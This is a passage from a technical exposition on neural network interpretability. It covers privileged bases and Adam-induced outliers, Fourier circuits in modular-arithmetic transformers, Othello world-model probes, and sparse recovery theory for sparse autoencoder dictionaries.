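The LRP map over time points marked the QRS complexes but showed little about how the network classified their width. The DictXAI scores, which could be sorted by atom width, suggested that the network mainly detected wide complexes and output "narrow" when it found none, whether or not it had detected narrow ones.

This led to the prediction that noise hiding the complexes would push the network towards "narrow", even though the heart had not changed. When the researchers tested this, moderate noise did shift the output in that direction, but very strong noise reversed the shift. This failure matters to doctors because a noisy recording could make a patient with a conduction problem look healthy.

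The prediction makes this better evidence than a plausible map, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Noise changes many things about a recording, and a network could favor "narrow" for another reason. The proposed mechanism also doesn't explain the reversal. A more direct test would change only the width of the complexes and compare the network's response with the scores.

The dictionary may also fit the input poorly. It allows 50 positions for atom centres, or about one every 200 milliseconds if they are spread evenly over the recording, while a QRS complex lasts only about 100 milliseconds. A complex that falls between two positions may need several badly placed atoms, just as a frequency between two Fourier atoms does, and their widths may not match that of the complex.

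## Neurons as a basis for a network's internal features

Although nothing about a recording makes one basis right for every model, some layers inside a network process their coordinates one at a time, which gives the neuron axes a special role in the computation. That role does not guarantee that features lie on those axes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

### Why a nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes

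A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU to each entry separately:

h = ReLU(Wx + b).

Rotating the axes before the ReLU gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. Suppose Wx + b is (1, −1) and the new coordinates are u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which is (0.71, 0.71) in the new coordinates. Changing coordinates first gives (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The only invertible matrices that always give the same result before or after ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number.

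The nonlinearity therefore creates a privileged basis. It also encourages features to align with the axes during training, because a feature with its own neuron can pass a threshold without other features shifting its value. But W can write a feature along any direction, and the next layer can read along any direction, so a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that single neurons correspond to features.

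### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain a space with no such nonlinearity. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. An MLP block, which is a small network inside each layer, reads the vector h with a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinearity σ and writes the result back with a matrix W_out:

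h′ = h + W_out σ(W_in h).

Let R be any rotation, with inverse Rᵀ. Multiplying both sides by R gives

Rh′ = Rh + (R W_out) σ((W_in Rᵀ)(Rh)).

The rotation cancels before it reaches the nonlinearity, so a block with the new matrices does the same computation on a rotated stream. If we change every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way, the whole network computes the same function in different coordinates. The normalization steps between layers barely interfere with this, because a vector's root mean square is the same in any orthonormal basis and the next matrix can absorb the learned scale for each coordinate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out only the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

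*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated language models to store their weights and activations with 4 bits per number. A few very large coordinates normally make this difficult because they stretch the range that the 4 bits must cover. The rotation spreads those values out without changing the model's output.

### Outliers in a space that should not have axes

If a network has no preferred axes in its residual stream, large features should spread over many coordinates. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers, certain coordinates instead reached up to 20 times the size of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates had absolute values above 6 for some tokens.

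They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. When the mean is zero, this equals the number of coordinates divided by the participation ratio. As calculated earlier for a random rotation, a random direction has a participation ratio of about a third of the number of coordinates, so its kurtosis is about 3. The trained model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 when they were randomly rotated.

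Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that works identically in every orthonormal basis. Rotating the trained network barely changed its test loss, so it did not depend on its axes to run. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. In the model whose layers all shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used. Only small tails remained in the model that gave every read and write its own rotation. The outliers therefore seem to develop when many layers share the same axes during training.

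The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent moves along (3, 1), while Adam's first step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that this gradient lies along one of them, Adam's first step follows the gradient. With Adam, the path of training therefore depends on the coordinates used to store the weights.

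Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, which Elhage and colleagues had not done. They trained two copies of a 12-million-parameter language model, one with Adam and one with gradient descent plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. They trained both models to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps with gradient descent, so the difference is not simply due to one model having learned less.

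In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found kurtosis values of 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which rescale each weight separately, and about 3 with gradient descent. A kurtosis of 140 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 5.5 in a layer of 768 coordinates, the standard width for a model of the size they mostly used. They also built a version of Adam that keeps its running estimates in a rotated basis. Combined with a change to the attention mechanism, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance.

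The effect goes beyond outliers. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, computes its scores from the product of two matrices. Rotating both matrices in the same way doesn't change this product. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56% in relative size.

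Adam may also benefit from the standard axes of the parameter space. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of that space, although some structured rotations did no harm or even helped. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rotated models that learned as well as the original, because rotating the residual stream leaves the neurons inside each MLP block alone, while rotating the parameter space can mix weights that have unrelated roles.

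High kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but not that features lie on them. The same few coordinates are large for every input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are artefacts of training that correspond to nothing meaningful in the text. Conversely, a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that features are spread across neurons. The kurtosis would also be 3 if every neuron held its own feature and the features' strengths were normally distributed.

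### Are neurons more meaningful than random directions?

Researchers can test whether neurons correspond to features by comparing them with other directions in the same layer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the held-out images that most activated each neuron. They then did the same for random directions v, choosing the images whose activations in that layer had the largest inner product with v.

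Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons and random directions looked equally meaningful, both in a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early photograph classifier. For example, one neuron responded to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning was in the activation space as a whole and not in its individual units.

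Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a quantitative test. They collected images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then divided the area of overlap between these regions and a concept's labels by the total area the two covered. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04.

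They then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet they had trained to recognize places. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer still held the same information. In an extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the top layers on both versions. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

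The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the images that activate a direction most strongly can be similar even if it responds to many unrelated things at slightly lower values. Zhou and colleagues saw this with a rotated detector for heads, whose top images looked highly consistent even though it matched heads less well than the original unit did over the whole dataset. The digits are also an easy case, since there are only ten kinds and almost any direction is likely to favour a few of them.

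Network Dissection uses a list of concepts chosen by people, so a unit that responds to something outside the list scores badly. The required overlap of 4% is also low, though the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. The test compares neurons only with random directions, so some carefully chosen directions might do better than either.

How closely neurons match concepts also depends on training. Batch normalization, which rescales activations to speed up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets a network rotate its internal axes more easily during training. So even an elementwise nonlinearity does not determine how closely those axes match concepts.

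### Spread-out latents and small circuits

Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from data, and many of their latents are spread over many neurons. In the layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, one latent responded to Arabic script. Its unit-length direction had coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. A random direction would have about 12 coefficients that large, so the latent was spread less evenly than a random direction but was still far from localized.

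A latent that combines many neurons is hard to trace back through the network. When a feature has its own neuron, that neuron's incoming weights show which earlier quantities activate it, but the value of a feature spread across a thousand neurons depends on a thousand nonlinear functions. Researchers sometimes make the calculation linear by replacing the MLP block with its derivative at one input. This approximation holds only near that input, and it can make a component look irrelevant when an intervention shows that it matters.

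A small set of neurons can still account for what a model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average values. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce its preference for the correct verb almost perfectly. Setting only those 200 to their averages nearly eliminated the preference.

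Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents used the output of each MLP block, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. Measuring before that multiplication made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, which the output lacks. But the hidden layer is also 3.5 times as wide as the output, so more features could each have their own neuron. Comparing neurons with random directions in the same hidden layer would help separate the two explanations.

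The difference in circuit size also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The gap closed with a form of LRP that treats each nonlinearity as linear for the given input. The latents came from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the experiment did not compare neurons with latents in the same space.

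The method found 257 important neurons for questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers sorted 23 neurons with clear descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

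A small circuit of neurons is compatible with dense latents, because the circuit lists the neurons that matter for one behaviour, and each of them may take part in many others. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. So these 200 neurons describe verb agreement compactly, but they may not be the variables that best explain how the model computes it.

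### A network that adds with sines and cosines

A proposed description is easier to check in a small network trained on a mathematical task, because researchers know which algorithms could solve the task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* examines a one-layer transformer that receives two numbers and outputs their sum modulo 113. Numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got the others right too.

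The network stores a vector of 128 entries for each of the 113 numbers. These vectors have no obvious pattern in the original coordinates. But if we take the Fourier transform of any one entry across the numbers 0 to 112, only a few frequencies have large coefficients. This Fourier basis is over the possible inputs, not the neurons, so rotating the network's internal axes would neither reveal nor hide these frequencies.

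The main network used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w = 2πk/113, the vector for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

In effect, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Going around a circle also takes care of the wrapping. To choose an answer, it gives each candidate c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

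cos(w(a + b − c))

over the five frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Five equally weighted frequencies widen the margin because their waves all peak together only at the correct answer, which scores 5, while the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

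Seeing sinusoids in the weights does not prove that the network uses them this way, so the researchers intervened. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only these five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple polynomials in the sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the sparsity of the embedding, because they test both the intermediate quantities and the output.

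According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these transformers used three to eight frequencies, while one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which for 113 numbers is all 56 available frequencies. A network can therefore use sinusoids even if its weights are not sparse in the Fourier basis. Changing the training settings can also produce a qualitatively different mechanism, so finding sinusoids does not show how a network combines them.

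*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in an image generator that learned to take images of numbers and produce an image of their sum. This model, too, encoded its inputs as periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities.

### Multiplication in the wrong Fourier basis

Transformers also learn multiplication modulo a prime, but for some time the same analysis seemed to fail. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies equally, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition.

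*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the dense spectrum came from the choice of basis. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The discrete logarithm of a number is its position in this list, counting from zero, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. The product of 2 and 6 is 12, which equals 5 modulo 7, and 5 has logarithm 2 + 3 = 5.

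If we put the nonzero numbers in this order before taking the Fourier transform, the network's embedding becomes sparse and its neurons fall into clear groups by frequency. The network takes discrete logarithms and then adds them the same way the networks trained on addition do.

An old result in number theory explains why the usual Fourier basis was unhelpful. Suppose a complex sinusoid in the discrete logarithm has a nonzero whole number of cycles, and its values are listed in numerical order, with a zero for the number 0. The ordinary Fourier coefficients of that list all have exactly the same size, except the one at frequency zero, which is zero. For modulus 113, a function with a single nonzero coefficient in the discrete-logarithm basis therefore has 112 coefficients of equal size in the usual basis. The flat spectrum was an accurate measurement, but it did not mean that the network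 had no simple structure.

### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from text along with everything else, so there is less reason to expect it to use one clean algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that several models represent numbers partly through periodic components, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by a method like the one in the small transformers. Similar circular features also appear for days and months.

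In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe arithmetic in the neuron basis. They found a small set of MLP neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. The model produces the correct answer when many such rules support it at once. In *Modular Arithmetic: Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit*, Baeumel and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits.

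These accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 3 has a period of 10, so its activation is also a combination of a few sinusoids with periods such as 10, 5 and 2. The neuron basis describes that rule concisely, and the Fourier basis does the same for the number representation that the neuron reads. But periodic structure alone can't show whether a model rotates angles or applies a collection of rules. Distinguishing these requires interventions for which the two accounts predict different effects.

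Barez and colleagues note that the large width of MLP layers seems to make their activations more interpretable without a learned dictionary. Neurons are therefore a reasonable first choice of basis inside an MLP block, but this argument does not apply to the residual stream.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs?

In the arithmetic examples, changing the basis was enough to make the structure visible. For a network trained on the board game Othello, it took a change of variables instead. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board as input.

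To find out whether the network tracked the board anyway, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, misclassified about a fifth of the squares. The error was about a quarter for an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer got the error below 2%, so the activations clearly encoded the board state, apparently in a nonlinear form.

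In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

The difference is easy to see with numbers. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The owner of the disc is then

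m = c · p,

which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Suppose the activations contain m and p along two directions. To recover the colour, a probe must multiply them, because c = m · p. If all four combinations of m and p are equally common, neither m nor p is correlated with c. A weighted sum of them with a cut-off can give the right colour for at most three of the four combinations. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product and get all four right.

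No change of basis could have improved the original linear probes, because if we rotate the activations, we can rotate a probe's weights in the same way and get exactly the same predictions. The solution was to probe for a different property of the board.

Both teams also edited the activations to change the state of a disc and checked whether the predicted moves matched the altered board. Both kinds of edit worked well, which shows that the network uses its representation of the board. The edits don't show which labels are better, because on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. "Mine" and "theirs" are more convenient labels because a single direction works on every turn, while the direction for "black" reverses whenever the turn changes.

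### Would a blind search have found these descriptions?

The right description of how a network does modular addition began with Tom Lieberum noticing a surprising periodicity inside the network. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. Familiarity with the task helped, since sinusoids are the natural functions on a circle of numbers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and that finding the right functions for other operations requires a more general theory.

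Singular value decomposition could have found part of the answer automatically. It breaks a matrix into orthogonal patterns and ranks them by strength. Suppose an embedding consists of a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. If the ten waves lie along orthogonal directions and each frequency has a different strength, the decomposition returns ten sinusoids without anyone supplying a Fourier basis. It cannot determine their phases, because the cosine and sine of each frequency are equally strong and any rotation of the pair fits equally well. It also doesn't reveal the trigonometric identities that describe how the network combines the waves.

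For multiplication, the same decomposition would also return just a few patterns, but they would look like noise in numerical order. An analyst could tell that the embedding has few dimensions without recognizing what they represent. Searching a library for the most concentrated basis would also fail unless someone had already included sinusoids in the discrete logarithm. There are more than 10^180 ways to order 112 numbers, too many to try.

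Nanda trained one linear probe on an Othello-playing network using only black's turns and another using only white's. Both worked, but their directions for "black" were nearly opposite. We would expect this if the network stored whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, but not if it stored the piece's colour.

A blind search might well find the direction for "mine" on some square, since the network represents it linearly, but the analyst would still have to work out what the direction means. If they compared it only with the colour of the piece on each square, they would find almost no correlation and could easily dismiss a direction that the network uses on every move.

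## When a sparse decomposition is unique

A dictionary that combines spikes and sinusoids can describe both a click and a rhythm with few atoms. But infinitely many lists of weights, called codes, then rebuild the same signal from those atoms. If two codes use equally few atoms but not the same ones, an explanation based on either code is arbitrary. Sparse recovery theory gives conditions that rule this out.

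### Spikes plus sinusoids

Together, the 64 spikes and 64 complex sinusoids for N = 64 form a dictionary of 128 atoms. If a signal has two different codes in this dictionary, subtracting one from the other gives weights that build the zero signal. In this difference, the spikes add up to some nonzero signal and the sinusoids add up to its negative. By the uncertainty principle, representing such a signal once in spikes and once in sinusoids takes at least 2/μ = 16 atoms in total. The difference has no more nonzero weights than the two codes have together, so the codes contain at least 16 atoms between them.

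Elad and Bruckstein proved that, for any two orthonormal bases, if a code has fewer than 1/μ atoms, no other code does. When 1/μ = 8, for example, if one code has fewer than 8 atoms, every other code must have at least 9.

The limit is exact, because a signal of eight equal, evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of eight sinusoids. If we remove one spike, the remaining seven are the unique sparsest code. The competing code uses nine atoms, the eight sinusoids plus one to subtract the removed spike.

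Knowing that a short code is unique doesn't help us find it. There are about 95 billion ways to choose 7 atoms from 128, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). Basis pursuit instead picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm) among all those that rebuild the signal exactly. This problem is easier because it is convex, and standard software can solve it.

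For example, to build (1, 1) from the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, basis pursuit uses only the third atom, because its weight would be √2, compared with a total weight of 2 for the first two. Minimizing the sum of squared weights would use all three atoms, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71.

Elad and Bruckstein proved that for two orthonormal bases, basis pursuit finds the sparsest code if that code has fewer than (√2 − ½)/μ atoms, or about 0.91/μ. For N = 64 this is 7.3, so basis pursuit finds every code of up to 7 atoms. An earlier bound by Donoho and Huo guaranteed this only for up to 4 atoms. For N = 128, codes of up to 11 atoms are guaranteed to be unique, but basis pursuit is guaranteed to find only those of up to 10. Elad and Bruckstein searched for an 11-atom code that basis pursuit misses but did not find one.

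### Arbitrary dictionaries

The subtraction argument works for any dictionary if we replace the uncertainty principle with the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weights, not all zero, combine them into the zero vector. The difference between two distinct codes for the same vector is a set of such weights, so the number of nonzero weights in it is at least the spark. A code that uses fewer atoms than half the spark is therefore the unique sparsest code.

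The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, so only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique. The 64 spikes and 64 sinusoids have a spark of 16. Random atoms in n dimensions have a spark of n + 1 with probability 1. This is the largest possible value, and it makes every code with at most n/2 atoms unique.

Computing the spark requires a search through sets of atoms, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. The coherence μ takes only pairs of atoms into account and gives a lower bound on the spark. Morgenshtern (2019), in *Compressed Sensing*, proves this in a few lines. Let the weights hⱼ combine unit atoms dⱼ into zero. Taking the inner product with one atom dᵢ gives

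hᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) hⱼ, so |hᵢ| ≤ μ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |hⱼ|.

If we add μ|hᵢ| to both sides, we find that no single weight can hold more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total absolute weight. At least 1 + 1/μ weights must then be nonzero, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code with k atoms is therefore the unique sparsest code if

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

Under the same condition, basis pursuit, which picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights, finds this code. Any other code for the same vector equals the true one plus a nonzero set of weights h that reconstructs the zero vector. Any k weights of h make up less than half of its total absolute weight. Adding h can lower the sum only at the k positions the true code uses, and by less than half of h's total. It raises the sum by more than half of that total at the other positions, so the true code has the smallest sum.

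Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, also succeeds under this condition. At each step, it adds the atom that best matches what is left of the signal and then refits all the weights.

The general condition gives a weaker guarantee than the one for two orthonormal bases. For the spikes and sinusoids, it covers decompositions of up to 4 atoms instead of 7, because it does not use the fact that many pairs of atoms are exactly orthogonal.

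### The guarantee at the scale of a sparse autoencoder

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 atoms for activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions. That many vectors can't all be nearly orthogonal. The Welch bound states that m unit vectors in n dimensions have a coherence of at least

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

For this SAE, the minimum μ is 0.0151, so 1/μ is at most 66.1 and the condition requires k < 33.6. The guarantee therefore covers at most 33 active atoms, even for a dictionary that reaches this minimum.

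Real dictionaries will have higher coherence than the minimum, because reaching it requires every pair of atoms to have the same absolute inner product. Random atoms would have a coherence of about 0.1, which reduces the guarantee to 5 active atoms. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces it to 1, whatever the other 65,534 atoms are like. A dictionary with separate atoms for two closely related features could easily contain such a pair.

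### Denser codes can also be unique

This calculation does not show that SAE codes are ambiguous, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Like the uncertainty principle, the condition depends only on the largest inner product.

If the dictionary is random apart from the pair with a cosine of 0.5, any 4,096 atoms are still linearly independent, including sets that contain the pair. The spark is therefore still 4,097, so codes with up to 2,048 atoms are still unique. The pair does make the codes less robust, because swapping one of its atoms for the other changes the signal less than swapping two orthogonal atoms would.

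Restricted isometry constants measure this robustness. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao defined them in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005). The constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ) Σcⱼ² ≤ |Σcⱼdⱼ|² ≤ (1 + δₛ) Σcⱼ²

whenever at most s of the weights cⱼ are nonzero. For orthonormal atoms it is zero. For the pair with a cosine of 0.5, δ₂ is 0.5, because equal and opposite weights produce a vector with only half the energy that orthogonal atoms would give.

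A dictionary has the restricted isometry property when its restricted isometry constants are small enough for the sparsity in question. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different k-atom codes never produce the same signal. If δ₂ₖ is smaller still, basis pursuit also finds the code and tolerates some noise.

Random dictionaries meet such conditions with far more active atoms than coherence allows. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the usual requirement as

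n ≥ C k log(m/k),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the sizes. For the SAE above, C = 2 would permit about 400 active atoms and C = 10 about 58. So the form of the result is encouraging, but the number depends heavily on the constant. A trained dictionary isn't random either, and no one knows an efficient way to verify the property for a given dictionary.

Experiments also show that the coherence condition is far stricter than necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, for which the condition covers only one-atom codes. In 100 trials with random sparse codes for each number of atoms, basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both recovered codes of up to 26 atoms.

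Low coherence alone does not guarantee that every sparse code is unique, because a signal made of equal, evenly spaced spikes can have two equally short codes even in a dictionary with nearly the lowest coherence possible. Tropp's *The Sparsity Gap* excludes such cases by drawing the weights from a continuous distribution. For the dictionary of spikes and sinusoids in 4,096 dimensions, his theorem implies that if a signal is built from 100 atoms with random weights, rebuilding it from entirely different atoms takes more than 540 of them. The worst-case theorem guarantees a minimum of only 28.

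Codes that share some atoms with the original are harder to rule out. In a dictionary with coherence at most 1/√n, a signal built from up to n/3 linearly independent atoms with random weights may have other codes of the same length, but each must share at least half of its atoms with the original. An analyst who found such a code would get much of the explanation right.

If both the choice of atoms and their weights are random, Tropp shows that the original code is very likely to be the unique sparsest one, as long as it uses no more than a constant times n/log m atoms. For the SAE, n/log m is about 370. The result also requires a dictionary that covers all directions evenly. The assumption that atoms are chosen at random fits language models poorly, because the features of a text occur in patterns. A passage of French poetry, for example, probably activates a group of related features, whose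 atoms may well be similar.

### Noise and one-step encoders

So far the atoms have rebuilt the signal exactly, but an SAE always leaves some error. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, treat this error as noise of norm at most ε. Their version of basis pursuit minimizes the sum of absolute weights among all codes that rebuild the signal to within ε. If the true code has k atoms and k < ¼(1 + 1/μ), the squared distance between the recovered weights and the true ones is at most

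4ε² / (1 − μ(4k − 1)).

The condition is twice as strict as before, so with the lowest possible coherence the SAE could have at most 16 active atoms. The error in the weights is at most 2.7 times the noise with 8 active atoms and 9.2 times with 16.

These moderate factors can still allow large errors if the noise is large. If an SAE fails to explain 10% of an activation vector's energy, the unexplained part has 32% of the vector's norm. With 8 active atoms, the bound then permits an error of nearly 90% of the vector's norm, which is almost as large as the code itself. Typical errors are smaller, and Donoho and colleagues found far better results in simulations than their theorems guarantee.

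If the true code is sparse enough and the analyst deliberately overstates the noise by a large enough factor, every atom that basis pursuit returns belongs to that code. This cautious setting may leave out weak atoms, but it is still useful for explanation, where a missing atom may do less harm than a false one.

These theorems assume that someone solves the optimization problem, whereas an SAE's encoder computes all its weights in one step. Bruckstein and colleagues explain that one step is enough when the atoms are orthonormal. The step takes the inner product of the signal with each atom, then shrinks every result towards zero by a fixed amount. When the atoms overlap, the method has to repeat the step many times, correcting for the part of the signal that the other atoms already account for.

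For the three atoms in the plane, suppose each encoder vector equals its atom and the bias subtracts 0.1. Given the input (1, 1), the encoder returns weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.31, so all three latents are active even though the third atom alone could build the input. Training can adjust the vectors and biases to reduce such false activations, but a one-step encoder may still miss a sparse code that is unique.

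### Learning the dictionary from data

An analyst who trains an SAE doesn't know the atoms in advance. Hillar and Sommer asked when the data determine both the atoms and the codes. In their setting, each signal is a noiseless combination of at most k atoms from a true dictionary of m atoms. The coding is unique if any dictionary of m atoms that can rebuild every signal from at most k atoms matches the true one, apart from the order and scaling (including sign) of its atoms.

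A sparse decomposition is provably unique under two conditions. First, the true dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, which means that different codes using k atoms always produce different signals. Second, the data must contain enough signals from every possible set of k atoms. If the weights are random, k + 1 signals from each set are enough with probability 1.

The theorem does not impose this restriction on the competing dictionary, so an analyst does not have to show that a training method produces only dictionaries that satisfy it. Any method that reconstructs all the data with codes this sparse has found the right atoms.

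The proof identifies the atoms from the subspaces they span. Signals built from the same k atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. A competing dictionary has only finitely many sets of k atoms, so if enough signals come from one true set, some k of them must also share a set in the competing dictionary. The two sets then span the same subspace. Once all the subspaces match, their intersections determine the individual atoms. For example, the plane through atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane through atoms 1 and 3 only along the line of atom 1.

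The amount of data the theorem requires grows very quickly with the number of atoms and the number active at a time. With 64 atoms and 3 active, there are 41,664 possible sets, so 166,656 signals are enough. With 65,536 atoms and 33 active, the theorem requires more than 10¹²³ signals. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion signals. Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their theorem requires, but how much less is an open problem.

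Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax several of these conditions. They allow noise and prove that, if it is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. They also show that the data need not contain every combination of atoms, only a collection of sets of atoms in which each atom appears equally often and, for each atom, the sets containing it have no other atom in common.

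For example, we can arrange 64 atoms in an 8 × 8 grid and use only its 8 rows and 8 columns as sets. Each atom is the only one in both its row and its column, so these 16 sets suffice instead of all 4.4 billion possible sets of 8 atoms. The theorem still requires about 31 billion signals from each set, because its proof allows for the worst possible competitor. In simulations with small collections, the probability of success approached 1 with a small fraction of the data the theorem requires.

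Their theorem also covers dictionaries that are too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a layer has. In the grid example, an analyst can miss at most one true atom for each surplus atom, so fitting 70 atoms still recovers at least 58 of the 64. The guarantee weakens when each atom belongs to more sets. If the sets are instead all the runs of 8 neighbouring atoms around a circle, fitting 70 atoms guarantees only 22 true ones, and fitting 74 guarantees none.

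A correct dictionary may also look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe dictionary learning on small patches of natural images after a random matrix had halved the number of dimensions. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches revealed the localized stripes that dictionary learning normally finds in natural images. The codes were right, so an analyst should not reject a dictionary just because its atoms are unreadable.

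These theorems describe any solution that fits the data well enough, but they don't show that training will find one. Learning a dictionary is a non-convex problem, so training may stop at a solution that fits worse.

### Atoms that always occur together

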